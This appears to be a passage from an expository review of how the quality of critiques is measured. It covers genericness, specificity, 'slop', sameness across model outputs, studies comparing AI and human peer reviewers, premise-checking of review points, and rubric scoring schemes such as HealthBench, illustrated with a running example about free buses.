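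A specific criticism can also be trivial. Critique B, the correction to the cost, applies to almost no other proposal, yet it does not weaken the councillor's case. The substitution test is therefore useful for finding sentences that need a closer look, but unreliable for grading them.

### Stock phrases and references

Fichtl and colleagues looked for generic criticism in reviews of 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL-235B each reviewed every paper, and the researchers compared these reviews with 192 human reviews of the same papers. They searched the reviews' weaknesses and suggestions for stock phrases that would suit almost any paper in the field, such as requests for more detailed analysis, real-world datasets or comparison with more recent work. They also counted how often reviews mentioned a figure, table, section or equation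 by number.

The table shows the main results. The range in the second column runs from the least common stock phrase to the most common. GranuScore automatically measures how fine-grained a text is, and lower scores mean finer detail.

| Reviewer | Reviews with a given stock phrase | Section references per review | Figure references per review | GranuScore | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
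| GPT-5 | 0–16% | 42.0 | 29.8 | 60.7 | 3,447 |
| Qwen | 4–48% | 8.3 | 10.8 | 70.0 | 2,579 |
| Llama | 18–74% | 0.0 | 0.3 | 70.1 | 1,893 |
| Humans | at most 7% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 68.4 | 454 |

Llama used its most common stock phrase in 37 of the 50 reviews, although the prompt told the models to avoid generic remarks and keep only their least generic points. Longer reviews have more room for such phrases, so length may explain part of the gap between Llama and the human reviewers. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-5 wrote the longest reviews and used far fewer stock phrases. Counting stock phrases also has the same weakness as the substitution test, because a request for real-world data is a stock phrase but may be exactly what a particular paper needs.

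GPT-5's reviews cited sections about 200 times as often as the human reviews did, though they were less than eight times as long. But the prompt told the models to cite evidence such as section titles and figure numbers, so the count partly measures how well they followed instructions. The count also misses references that human reviewers make by quoting a sentence or mentioning "the second experiment". Most importantly, a reference identifies the passage being criticized but doesn't show that anything is wrong with it. For example, "Section 2 ignores the complexity of transport" contains a reference but is as empty as Critique A.

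The two measures of detail also give different results for Qwen. Its reviews contained far more references than the human ones but were slightly more abstract on GranuScore. GPT-5's reviews, with their forty-two section references, were more detailed than human reviews on both measures. But when Fichtl and colleagues limited each review to the number of weaknesses that a typical human reviewer raised, GPT-5 covered only about as many of the other reviewers' concerns as a human did.

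The same reviews contain padding that neither a phrase count nor a reference count would catch. The ICLR form has a field for whether a paper needs an ethics review, and "No ethics review needed" is an accepted answer. Qwen's median answer was 1,089 characters long, because it restated the conference's policy and explained why no review was necessary. Llama's median answer was 23 characters. But when Llama reviewed 31 papers from the journal *Nature Communications*, five of its reviews degenerated into strings of short, unsupported compliments, and one ended with 64 of them in a row.

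### Specificity and length

Researchers can ask people how specific a criticism is instead of counting phrases. Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) did this in *FOXGLOVE* with feedback on 69 argumentative essays by American twelfth-graders. Fourteen trained writing instructors, two per essay, wrote 696 comments. Four models (Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-5.2, Qwen3-Next 80B and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote another 1,644 under nearly the same instructions. Each comment addressed one goal, such as giving evidence or answering a counterclaim, and all but the general comments were attached to particular sentences.

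Two other instructors then rated 105 of the comments, from five essays, without knowing who had written them. They scored seven qualities, including specificity, which meant pointing out the exact issue and explaining why it was a problem. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models' sentence-level comments averaged 3.80 for specificity and the instructors' averaged 1.96, the largest gap on any of the seven qualities. The raters' agreement was only fair, with a weighted kappa of about 0.36, so the averages are more informative than the score of any one comment.

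The models' comments were also longer, averaging 87 words against the instructors' 38. Liu and colleagues had told the raters that length should not affect specificity and that a vague comment should score badly even if it was long, but length still accounted for 75% of the variance in specificity scores. Each extra word was associated with a score 0.033 points higher. Adjusting for length reduced the gap between models and instructors from 1.85 points to 0.45.

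The raters may have mistaken length for detail, but naming a problem and explaining why it matters takes words, and a comment as short as "Needs evidence" cannot do both. If specific comments have to be longer, adjusting for length removes part of a real difference. The adjustment is probably also too large because the regression included length but not whether a person or a model had written the comment, so it could attribute to length some of the difference between the two groups. The remaining 0.45 is better read as a cautious estimate of the models' advantage than as its true size.

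Comments attached to specific sentences could also be imprecise. GPT-5.2's comments covered 88% of the average essay and Claude Sonnet 4.5's covered 82%, compared with 43% for an instructor's. A student who gets back an essay with nearly every sentence highlighted learns little about where to start. The study does not show which feedback would improve essays more, because no students revised their essays in response.

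### Measuring "slop"

In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) tried to define "slop", the popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from a model. They asked 19 experts in writing, journalism, linguistics, language technology and philosophy what makes a text slop, and drew seven problems from the answers: low density of information, irrelevance, factual errors, bias, repetitive or formulaic structure, incoherence and unsuitable tone. Low density and irrelevance are closest to what the LMCA rubric calls dead weight. Factual errors have little connection to dead weight, since a false sentence can still make an argument.

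Three professional copy-editors used this list to mark up news articles and short answers to search queries, some written by people and some by models. Before marking anything, they said whether each text was slop overall. All three editors worked on the same 45 articles and 10 answers so that the researchers could compare their markings. Between 64% and 80% of the passages that one editor highlighted overlapped with another's. This figure is not corrected for chance overlap, which increases when editors highlight more text.

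The editors barely agreed on the overall label. Cohen's kappa for the three pairs was −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. The editors called only about 36% of texts slop, which may have lowered kappa. But Gwet's AC1, which is less affected when one label is rare, was also low, between 0.07 and 0.21. They agreed more on the news articles. People seem able to notice many of the same bad passages and still disagree about how many it takes to spoil a text.

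All seven marked problems were significant predictors of the overall label across the whole collection, and irrelevance was the strongest. Low density, irrelevance and poor style mattered most in news articles, while factual errors and structure mattered most in the short answers. Density unsurprisingly mattered less in the short answers, since 55 words leave little room for padding. A definition of slop that suits journalism may therefore be wrong for a two-sentence objection.

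Automatic measures did poorly. The best one used features of sentence structure and had an AUROC of 0.68. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen slop text scores higher than a randomly chosen text without the label, so 0.5 is chance. GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini labeled between 3% and 8% of texts as slop, and their agreement with the editors was close to zero. Stronger models have appeared since, but they would still struggle to match a label on which the editors did not agree.

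Shaib and colleagues also asked GPT-5 to look for one problem at a time. It then found at least one bad passage in 80% of articles, while the editors found one in 82%. Of the articles GPT-5 flagged, the editors had marked something in 81%. The researchers took these results as broad agreement about which articles contain slop, but flagging articles at random would have done about as well, because the editors marked something in 82% of all the articles.

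### Sameness across many outputs

People also complain that models all write the same thing. This is a separate fault from genericness, and a set of critiques can have one without the other. If fifty models review the bus proposal and all write Critique C, their outputs are identical but not generic, because an objection about parking charges and bus fares would not apply to most other plans. If instead one model asks for more evidence, another says the proposal neglects stakeholders and a third warns against simple solutions, their critiques differ but are all generic.

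To test whether a critic's objections are generic, a researcher compares its critiques of different positions, as Fichtl and colleagues did when they looked for the same phrases in reviews of 50 papers. To test for sameness, the researcher compares critiques of one position, written by different critics or by the same model asked more than once. A single critique can be generic, but sameness is a relation between two or more critiques.

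Sameness is not always bad, since a good set of critics should converge on Critique C if it is the best objection to free buses. But if a council consults ten models and all ten raise parking, it has only one objection to consider. If the models share training data or habits, their agreement is weak evidence that the objection is right.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured the similarity of answers to 100 open-ended requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". Each of 25 models answered each request 50 times. Another model converted each answer into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the researchers compared the embeddings by cosine similarity. This is the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and near 0 when the texts are unrelated.

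When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page, word for word. Two answers to one request share a topic and much of their vocabulary even if their ideas differ, so 0.8 is less striking than it looks beside the similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 between answers to different requests. Jiang and colleagues say in their revised paper that this lower figure is not a matched baseline.

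Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They reanalysed answers from Jiang and colleagues' models and picked out pairs that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So the models' answers are still more alike than answers with different ideas, but by much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

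Schaeffer and colleagues also had a model label what each answer compared time to. Of the 750 answers they collected from 15 newer models, 80.5% used a river, as did 90.2% of the answers in the original data. These figures need a human baseline, because people have likened time to a river since antiquity. The researchers began a small pilot with crowdworkers but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that models had written most of the submissions.

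In FOXGLOVE, when two models commented on how an essay handled counterclaims, their comments addressed overlapping sentences 66% of the time, compared with 36% for two instructors. For comments on claims, the figures were 27% and 17%. The models may focus on a narrower range of issues than the instructors, but they also highlighted more of each essay, which alone would make their comments overlap more often.

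## Incisive criticism: importance beyond correctness

A criticism is *incisive* if it is correct, important and not obvious to a competent reader. It can meet any two of these conditions and still fail the other. Suppose three more people reply to the councillor's plan for free buses:

- Critique D: "Most of the traffic is lorries passing through, and their drivers can't switch to the bus."
- Critique E: "The $4 million is what the town took in fares last year, which was a leap year."
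- Critique F: "The last bus leaves at five, before most people finish work."

D would be a serious objection if true, and few people would have thought of it. But if a traffic count shows that lorries are a small part of the traffic, D is false, and the councillor has lost an afternoon finding that out. E is true and few others would notice it, but one day's fares come to only about $11,000. F is true and does at least as much damage as Critique C, because commuters can't go home on a bus that has already left. But F is not incisive, because everyone in the town knows the timetable.

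F may still be the most useful thing the council hears, because an obvious objection that nobody has answered can be enough to reject a plan. Originality matters more to someone who has already thought hard about the plan and wants to know what they missed. What is obvious also depends on the reader. A transport consultant from another city, for example, would probably think of parking charges before bus timetables.

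F would keep its full strength under Cooper and colleagues' rubric even if the rater had already thought of it. F also contradicts the councillor's forecast, so the forecast doesn't already account for it. Insight affects only the overall score, and only slightly. The dataset has no separate score for insight, so it can't show how often strong critiques are also unexpected.

### Forty-five scientists and 2,960 criticisms

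In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) measured correctness and importance separately. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and some from models. The researchers also checked which of the models' points no human reviewer had raised, which is relevant to how obvious those points were.

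Most earlier studies compared a model's overall score or accept-or-reject recommendation with the human reviewers' verdict. But two reviewers can both recommend rejection for unrelated reasons, and one of those reasons may be baseless. Human verdicts are also an unreliable standard. When the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent some submissions to two committees, each rejected about half of what the other accepted. Kim and colleagues therefore split every review into individual criticisms, each about one aspect of the paper.

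All 82 papers had public reviews and a public draft from before the review, so the models could read what the human reviewers had read. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each reviewed the papers as an agent that could open the figures, supplementary files and code, run programs and search the web, except for the publishers' sites. The scientists, about half of them faculty members, rated papers in their own subfields.

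Scientists rated each criticism in up to three steps. They first decided whether its main point was correct and clearly stated, and had to answer no if they had any doubt. Only correct criticisms were then rated for importance. "Significant" meant insightful and helpful for improving the paper, "marginally significant" covered points such as typos, and "not significant" meant that the reviewer should have left the point out. If a criticism was at least marginally significant, the scientist judged whether its evidence was sufficient.

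With this order, raters don't have to judge the importance of a problem that does not exist, but a reviewer's average importance score also excludes their incorrect criticisms. Kim and colleagues therefore also used a composite measure, the share of criticisms that were correct, fully significant and well supported. After rating the criticisms of a paper, each scientist also picked the paper's best and worst human reviews. The counts below include second ratings of the criticisms for 27 papers.

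| Reviewer | Criticisms rated | Correct | Correct and significant | Also well supported | Composite, averaged by paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 442 | 384 | 260 | 259 | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 475 | 402 | 261 | 260 | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 460 | 380 | 249 | 236 | 50.2% |
| Top-rated human | 1,139 | 1,066 | 570 | 544 | 48.2% |
| Lowest-rated human | 833 | 716 | 272 | 244 | 36.2% |

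The top-rated human reviewers made the fewest errors, with 92.3% of their criticisms correct when averaged by paper, against 86.2% for GPT-5.2, 83.7% for Claude and 81.9% for Gemini. But GPT-5.2's correct criticisms were more often significant (68%, against 53% for the top-rated humans). This more than made up for its errors, and its lead over them on the composite score is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.009). Claude and Gemini had smaller leads over the top-rated humans, which could easily be chance. All three models clearly beat the lowest-rated humans.

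The evidence criterion removed only one of GPT-5.2's 260 significant points and 26 of the top-rated humans' 570, so the composite mainly measures how often a reviewer says something both true and important.

### Does the comparison favour the models?

The models were instructed to report at most five issues, all significant, and they averaged 4.2 per review. Human reviews averaged 8.8, and one contained 72. Journal reviewers often list typos and unclear labels so the authors can fix them, and every such remark lowers the reviewer's composite score.

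Kim and colleagues think the cap holds the models to a stricter standard. They averaged by paper so that long reviews, such as one with 72 points, would not dominate. That works, but the small remarks in a long review still lower its own percentage. A fairer test would have compared the models' points with the five that each human reviewer considered most important.

The percentages also don't show how much useful criticism each review contained. The top-rated human reviews received 544 fully positive ratings and GPT-5.2's received 259. This may explain why the scientists were less impressed when they judged whole reviews. They thought GPT-5.2's review matched or beat the best human one in 48.6% of their assessments. In about a quarter of the assessments, they did not think it matched even the worst human review.

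The scientists could also tell which criticisms came from models. The models' points had a fixed layout of claim, quotations and comments, while the human ones were plain paragraphs. The survey at the end also used labels such as "AI Reviewer 1". Knowing the source could have made the scientists harsher or more generous. The layout probably raised the models' ratings for evidence, because the prompt required quotations for every point.

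A second scientist independently rated 908 of the criticisms. Most criticisms were correct and well supported, which lowers Cohen's kappa, so Kim and colleagues rely more on Gwet's AC1.

| Question | Agreement | Cohen's kappa | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it correct? | 85.8% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| How significant is it? | 59.9% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Is the evidence sufficient? | 88.0% | 0.12 | 0.86 |

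By raw agreement and AC1, the scientists agreed least about importance, which is where the models gained their lead. Random disagreement mostly averages out over hundreds of ratings, but if most scientists shared a taste for technical detail, the models would have benefited throughout. The journals later published all 82 papers, so the study is also weak evidence on whether models can spot a flaw serious enough to justify rejecting a paper.

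### Points that no human reviewer raised

Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper to find out how often reviewers made the same point. Two criticisms matched if they were the same complaint about the same part of the paper, even if the evidence differed. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, their criticisms don't match, because the complaints differ.

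There were 65,704 pairs, so GPT-5.4 did the matching. On 164 pairs with known answers, it found 87.1% of the real matches and wrongly reported a match for 3.2% of the other pairs. The researchers corrected for these errors. If π is the true share of matching pairs and *p* is the share that the judge reports, then

*p* = 0.871π + 0.032(1 − π), so π ≈ (*p* − 0.032) / 0.84

The judge labeled about 6% of pairs from two different human reviewers as matches. The corrected figure is about 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 7.7%. For pairs from two different models, the corrected figure is 21%, with an interval from 16% to 25%.

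The models do repeat one another more, but a sevenfold ratio exaggerates the difference because the models' reviews were shorter. Suppose two reviewers each make four points and have two in common. Then 2 of the 16 possible pairs match, or 12.5%. If they each make nine points and have two in common, 2 of 81 pairs match, or 2.5%. The share of matching pairs falls fivefold, but the share of each reviewer's points that the other also made falls only from a half to two ninths. Models that report only the main problems are also more likely to make the same points than people who add many small ones.

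About 26% of the models' criticisms matched none raised by a human reviewer. Of these unmatched criticisms, 81.8% were correct, about the same as for the matched ones, and 48.1% passed all three tests. So about one in eight of all the models' criticisms (26% × 48.1%), or roughly one for every two reviews, were unmatched and passed all three tests. This is the study's closest estimate of how often the models were incisive, but it is probably too high, because a human reviewer may have noticed a problem and not thought it worth mentioning.

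The 26% also does not show that models are more original than people. A second human reviewer made only 25.8% of the points in a human review, so two other reviewers together could have made at most about 52% of them. On a panel of three, then, nobody else raised at least 48% of a reviewer's points. The comparison is rough, because a model's points had up to three human reviews to match and a human's had only two, and many of the unshared human points may have been minor.

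The models also missed many of the human reviewers' criticisms. Together, the three models commented on the same parts of the paper as 83% of the human criticisms, but they made the same complaint as only 46% of them. That share was 59% for human criticisms that passed all three tests, so an editor who replaced the human reviewers with these models would have lost about four in ten of the humans' best points.

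### Errors of emphasis

Kim and colleagues sorted the scientists' 260 comments on specific weaknesses in the models' reviews into 16 groups. The largest group, with 54 comments, was about ignorance of a field's norms. The next largest were about harsh or out-of-scope demands (46), claims that something was missing when the paper contained it (37), repetition across the three models (28), and vague or wordy reviews without a clear recommendation (24).

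In one example, GPT-5.2 generated the criticism that a particle-physics paper gave too little detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist agreed that the details were missing but called the comment irrelevant, because CERN, the European physics laboratory, keeps such information internally and does not expect authors to publish it. An outsider who objects to secrecy may be making an important point about the field, since a field's customs can be bad. But the rating measures whether a criticism would help these authors improve this paper under the rules they work by.

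Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, found similar complaints at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Each of the 22,977 papers that went to full review got human reviews and one clearly labelled AI review without a score. Authors, reviewers and senior committee members returned 5,834 optional questionnaires about individual reviews, answering on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for finding technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points they hadn't considered. But they thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasise minor issues, by 0.38 points, and to contain technical errors, by 0.22.

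Among reviewers and committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a human would probably have caught, and 14.0% disagreed. People with strong feelings about AI reviews may have been more likely to respond, and everyone knew which reviews a model had written.

Models may also raise different kinds of problem from human reviewers. Yang, Thelwall and He (2026), in *Beyond Human-Likeness*, compared human reviews of 11,560 submissions to ICLR 2025 with reviews by Gemma3-27B, an open model much smaller than the leading ones. On average, 45.1% of the weaknesses in a paper's human reviews concerned its ideas, its significance or its authors' awareness of its limits, compared with 37.9% in Gemma's review. Gemma wrote more about procedure and more often gave an explicit reason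 for a complaint. Human reviewers' questions more often pointed authors towards a specific revision.

A criticism of procedure can be as important as a criticism of ideas. If a programming error has leaked the test answers into a model's training data, for example, the results may be worthless however good the ideas are. The comparison therefore shows what reviewers pay attention to but doesn't show how good their judgement is.

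Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that told Gemma to concentrate on things like the importance of the problem, the contribution and alternative explanations. On a sample of 600 papers, the share of high-level weaknesses rose only from 37.7% to 40.6%, still below the human 44.6%. The form of the arguments changed most. On a scale from 1 (a bare claim) to 5 (a criticism that deals with a counterargument), Gemma's average rose from 1.77 to 2.96, while the human average was 1.58.

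The researchers called a weakness "expert-like" if it was both high-level and explicitly reasoned. Under the new prompt, 37.7% of the weaknesses Gemma identified were expert-like, compared with only 8.8% of those human reviewers identified. Because so few of the human reviewers' points qualified, the definition probably captures a way of writing rather than expertise. Gemma also did the classifying in the main analysis, and its agreement with a human check was modest, with kappas between 0.31 and 0.58 on the main measures. However, most of the original differences between Gemma and the human reviewers reappeared when another model, Qwen3-32B, did the reviewing, the classifying or both.

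### Rebuilding a criticism's premises

Other failures in Kim and colleagues' study were plain misreadings. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that an air-quality paper had not corrected a known bias in climate models, although the paper included the correction and an equation for it.

Human reviewers make such mistakes too. *ReviewScore* (Ryu, Jang and colleagues, 2025) calls a criticism misinformed if it rests on a false premise, and a question misinformed if the paper already answers it. Fifteen graduate students examined 657 points from reviews of 40 papers submitted to ICLR between 2021 and 2023, and found that 15.2% of the criticisms and 26.4% of the questions were misinformed.

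A false premise is easy to miss when the critic leaves it unstated. Ryu and colleagues therefore had a model rewrite each argument as a list of premises and a conclusion. Critique C might become:

1. Drivers pay to park in town.
2. Parking costs more than the bus fare.
3. A fare does not deter anyone who already pays a larger charge to drive.
4. So the fare is not what keeps drivers off the bus.

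C does not state premise 3, but the argument needs it. Premise 1 is false for commuters who park free at work.

The model then translates its list into formal logic, and a separate program checks whether the premises imply the conclusion. If they don't, the model tries again. If they do, the model translates the logic back into English and judges whether the result is faithful to the original criticism. The process can repeat for up to ten rounds. A person or another model then scores each premise in the final list from 1 to 5 for accuracy. Under the stricter of two scoring methods, the whole argument counts as misinformed if any premise scores 1 or 2.

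Models agreed with people more when both judged arguments premise by premise instead of as a whole. Ryu and colleagues measured agreement with F1, which combines *precision*, the share of flagged points that are misinformed, with *recall*, the share of misinformed points that the model flags. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), and a perfect score is 1. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, F1 was 0.14 for whole arguments and 0.47 for separate premises. But the human verdicts also changed with the method, so the gain doesn't prove that the model became better at catching the same bad criticisms. Across all types of review point, the eight models tested had F1 scores of about 0.4 to 0.5, too low for a conference to discard criticisms based on the models' judgments alone.

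The method also tests only correctness. Critique E, about the leap year, would pass with every premise intact.

### PeerReview Bench

Kim and colleagues turned their ratings into PeerReview Bench, a benchmark of 78 papers on which a model judge takes the scientists' place. Precision here is the share of a model's criticisms that the judge finds correct, significant and well supported. Recall is the share of the best human criticisms, those that two scientists had rated fully positive, that the model also makes. These are some of the scores from May 2026, in per cent:

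| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.5 | 38.4 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.5 | 39.0 | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.8 | 35.5 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.9 | 32.3 | 47.4 |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 53.4 | 37.7 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 93.8 | 26.6 | 41.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.6 | 13.9 | 22.6 |

Newer versions did not score higher. GPT-5.4 was more precise than GPT-5.2 but made fewer criticisms, 3.6 per paper against 4.1, and matched fewer of the human ones. The limit of five criticisms lowers recall. When the researchers allowed GPT-5.4 fifteen, it wrote 7.4 on average, and recall rose to 42.3% and F1 to 58.6%. Precision did not fall, which is some evidence that the cap alone did not make the models look good in the main study.

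That evidence depends on the model judge, which seems generous. The scientists rated 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, while the judge's figure was 88.9%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures were much closer, at 50.2% and 53.4%. The benchmark used fresh reviews and a later version of the agent software, which may explain part of the gap. But Kim and colleagues also report that the judge is too lenient towards technically detailed criticisms, which may have raised GPT-5.2's figure.

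Recall also measures incisiveness poorly. A model would score zero if all the problems it found were serious ones that every human reviewer had missed. The benchmark rewards models for raising the same points as good reviewers. Models that do this are useful to an editor who is short of reviewers, but less useful to an author who already has three good reviews.

### Revisions and changed minds

We can also test a criticism's importance by what it leads people to do. If Critique C matters, the councillor should rewrite the proposal or the council should vote differently. *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) surveys several systems that use such evidence. GoodPoint uses authors' responses to identify feedback that is both valid and actionable, RbtAct learns from authors' rebuttals, and ActReview treats reviewing as a process that ends in a revised paper.

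Authors know their work well and can often tell when a reviewer has misread it. When Ryu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 the authors' replies, its F1 for detecting misinformed points rose from 0.45 to 0.50. But authors also have an interest in dismissing criticism, and they don't revise in proportion to its importance. The councillor can address Critique B in a few seconds by changing $4 million to $4.1 million, whereas accepting Critique C might mean giving up the plan. Ranking critiques by counting revisions could therefore put B above C. Because reviewers influence whether a paper is accepted, authors may also make changes they consider pointless.

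Reviewers have less reason to defend a paper than the people who wrote it. Biswas and colleagues report that 13.8% of the AAAI-26 reviewers and committee members who answered said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. The AI reviews could still have been good despite the low figure, since some of these people had probably already found the same problems themselves. A changed evaluation also may not be a better one. The study had no comparison group, because every paper in full review received an AI review.

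In 2025, ICLR ran a randomised trial on more than 20,000 reviews, in which a model gave human reviewers feedback on their reviews. According to Kim and colleagues, the feedback nudged reviewers towards more specific and actionable comments, and Yang and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that such feedback can work. The trial is good evidence that model feedback changes how people write reviews, but weaker evidence about whether their comments address important problems, because a comment about a typo can also be specific and actionable.

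A more direct experiment would be to show a criticism to a random half of a paper's judges and compare their verdicts with the other half's. A false but persuasive criticism such as Critique D could also change verdicts, so someone would still have to count the lorries to check whether it is true.

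## Rubrics: breaking quality into criteria

A rubric replaces one large judgement about a text with several smaller ones. Teachers have long graded essays this way. Two graders who can't agree on whether an essay is good may still agree on whether the writer states the assumption they are attacking. But someone has to choose the criteria and decide how to combine the results, and these choices can give the worse of two critiques the higher score.

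### Design choices

A rubric's designer has to decide how finely to divide quality. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*. A *holistic* rubric gives one overall judgement. An *analytic* rubric gives a separate score for each of several dimensions, such as clarity and strength. An *atomic* rubric is a list of statements, each of which is true or false of the text. Holistic grading is quick, but a writer can't tell what to fix from a single score such as 0.4.

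A rubric can be shared across tasks or written for a single task. The criterion "names the argument's key assumption" suits any critique, but "says that the fare may not be what keeps drivers away" suits only critiques of the free-bus proposal. Shared criteria make scores easier to compare across tasks, while task-specific ones make it clearer what the grader should look for. Many rubrics use both kinds. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) pairs each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases with 30 criteria. About 42% of the criteria apply to only one case.

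Yes/no criteria are easier to check than scales, but they can't distinguish a reason that refutes an assumption from one that only weakens it. They also work badly unless each tests only one thing. If the criterion is "Names the key assumption and defeats it", a grader won't know how to mark an essay that names the assumption but doesn't defeat it. A scale allows partial credit, but graders have to agree on what a score like 0.6 means.

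Experts usually write the most trusted criteria, but the work takes a lot of time. Physicians spent about 8 to 16 hours preparing each ClinConsensus case and another 2 to 4 hours reviewing it. Models can write criteria with far less human effort, and several studies from 2026 test how good those criteria are.

A rubric can count every criterion equally, as Zheng and colleagues' rubric does, or give some more weight than others. It can also deduct points for bad content. If a rubric only adds points, a critique that invents a statistic may score as well as an honest one.

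### Adding up the criteria

The usual score is a weighted sum divided by the total weight. Let *wᵢ* be the weight of criterion *i*, and let *xᵢ* be 1 if the text satisfies it and 0 if not. Then

score = (*w₁x₁* + *w₂x₂* + … + *wₙxₙ*) / (*w₁* + *w₂* + … + *wₙ*)

Suppose the council uses this formula to grade two critiques of the free-bus proposal. One is a tidy essay that summarises the councillor's case, identifies its assumption that the fare is what keeps drivers away, and considers how the councillor might defend it, but never gives a good reason to think it false. The other reads, in full, "You assume the fare puts drivers off. They already pay more than that to park."

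| Criterion | Weight | Tidy essay | Short critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises the position fairly | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Names the key assumption | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives a reason or counterexample that defeats it | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Considers a reply | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Is well organised | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Score | 10 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The essay scores higher than the short critique, although only the critique gives the council a reason to doubt the forecast. That decisive reason is worth more than any other criterion, but the essay earns a total of 5 points for its summary, reply and organisation. The short critique would score higher only if the decisive reason were worth more than 5 points.

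Other ways of combining the same verdicts give different results:

| Rule | Tidy essay | Short critique |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Weighted sum, but 0 without the decisive reason | 0 | 0.5 |
| Naming the assumption × defeating it | 0 | 1 |
| All five criteria multiplied together | 0 | 0 |
| Weighted sum, but 0 with fewer than three criteria met | 0.7 | 0 |

Multiplying the scores for naming and defeating the assumption reverses the ranking, much as multiplying centrality by strength would in Cooper and colleagues' rubric. The ranking is also reversed when graders give partial credit. Suppose a grader gives the essay 0.2 for a feeble reason and the short critique 0.8 for a good one. The products are 0.2 and 0.8, while the weighted sums are 0.76 and 0.44. But multiplying all five criteria gives both critiques zero, because each scores zero on at least one criterion.

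The order also reverses if an essay must meet one criterion before the others count, much as Kim and colleagues rated importance only for correct criticisms. The drawback is that the score then depends heavily on one judgment. If a grader wrongly credits the essay with a decisive reason, its weighted sum rises from 0.7 to 1, but its score under the stricter rule rises from 0 to 1.

Model judges don't reliably enforce such a requirement. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave judges human-written rubrics and found that the judges sometimes noted a response's failure on an essential point but preferred it anyway because it was better explained. In one case, the task required a real quarterback, but the judge chose a response with an invented one because it met four of the five criteria. It is probably safer to collect a separate verdict on each criterion and use ordinary software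 to enforce the requirement.

Zheng and colleagues require a response to meet a minimum number of criteria instead of a particular one. A response to one of their medical cases gets no credit unless it meets at least 10 of the 30 criteria. It gets 1/21 for meeting 10, 2/21 for 11, and so on up to 1 for all 30. They chose 10 because physicians' own responses to 285 cases met 10.19 criteria on average. The rule stops a response from earning credit for a few scattered points. But it treats all criteria alike, so meeting 10 minor ones is enough to earn credit, and in the bus example a minimum of three would only hurt the better critique.

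Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, propose checking a rubric's weights by calculating the score of a text that fails one essential criterion and satisfies all the others. If the decisive reason is the essential criterion in the bus rubric, such a text scores 0.7, the same as the tidy essay.

Aich and colleagues also checked whether rubric writers give more weight to more important criteria. For each task, GPT-5.5 generated a panel of five expert personas, who voted on whether each criterion was essential. Of 48 expert-written rubrics, 10 put more weight on the criteria that the panel considered less essential. This shows only that a model and the human writers disagreed about importance, and the writers may sometimes have been right.

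### HealthBench and its successors

Many later rubric systems follow HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025 to test models on conversations about health. For 5,000 conversations, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion has a point value, which is negative if the criterion describes undesirable content. A model, originally GPT-4.1, decides separately whether a response meets each criterion. The score is the points earned divided by the total positive points available.

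Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, an open-source version of the test, illustrates the scoring with a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles and whose doctor wants her to start insulin. A response earns 5 points for explaining why people need insulin, 7 for covering safety monitoring, 6 for addressing her fear and 4 for telling her to consult her doctor about doses. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. A response that earns all the points and avoids both deductions scores 22/22, or 1.

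If the same response also invented a clinical fact, it would get 14/22, or about 0.64. An accurate response that covered only the reasons for insulin and the safety monitoring would get 12/22, or about 0.55. So a thorough response with a fabrication can score higher than an accurate but incomplete one, even with a large deduction. Whether that ranking is right depends on the fabrication, which the formula can't account for.

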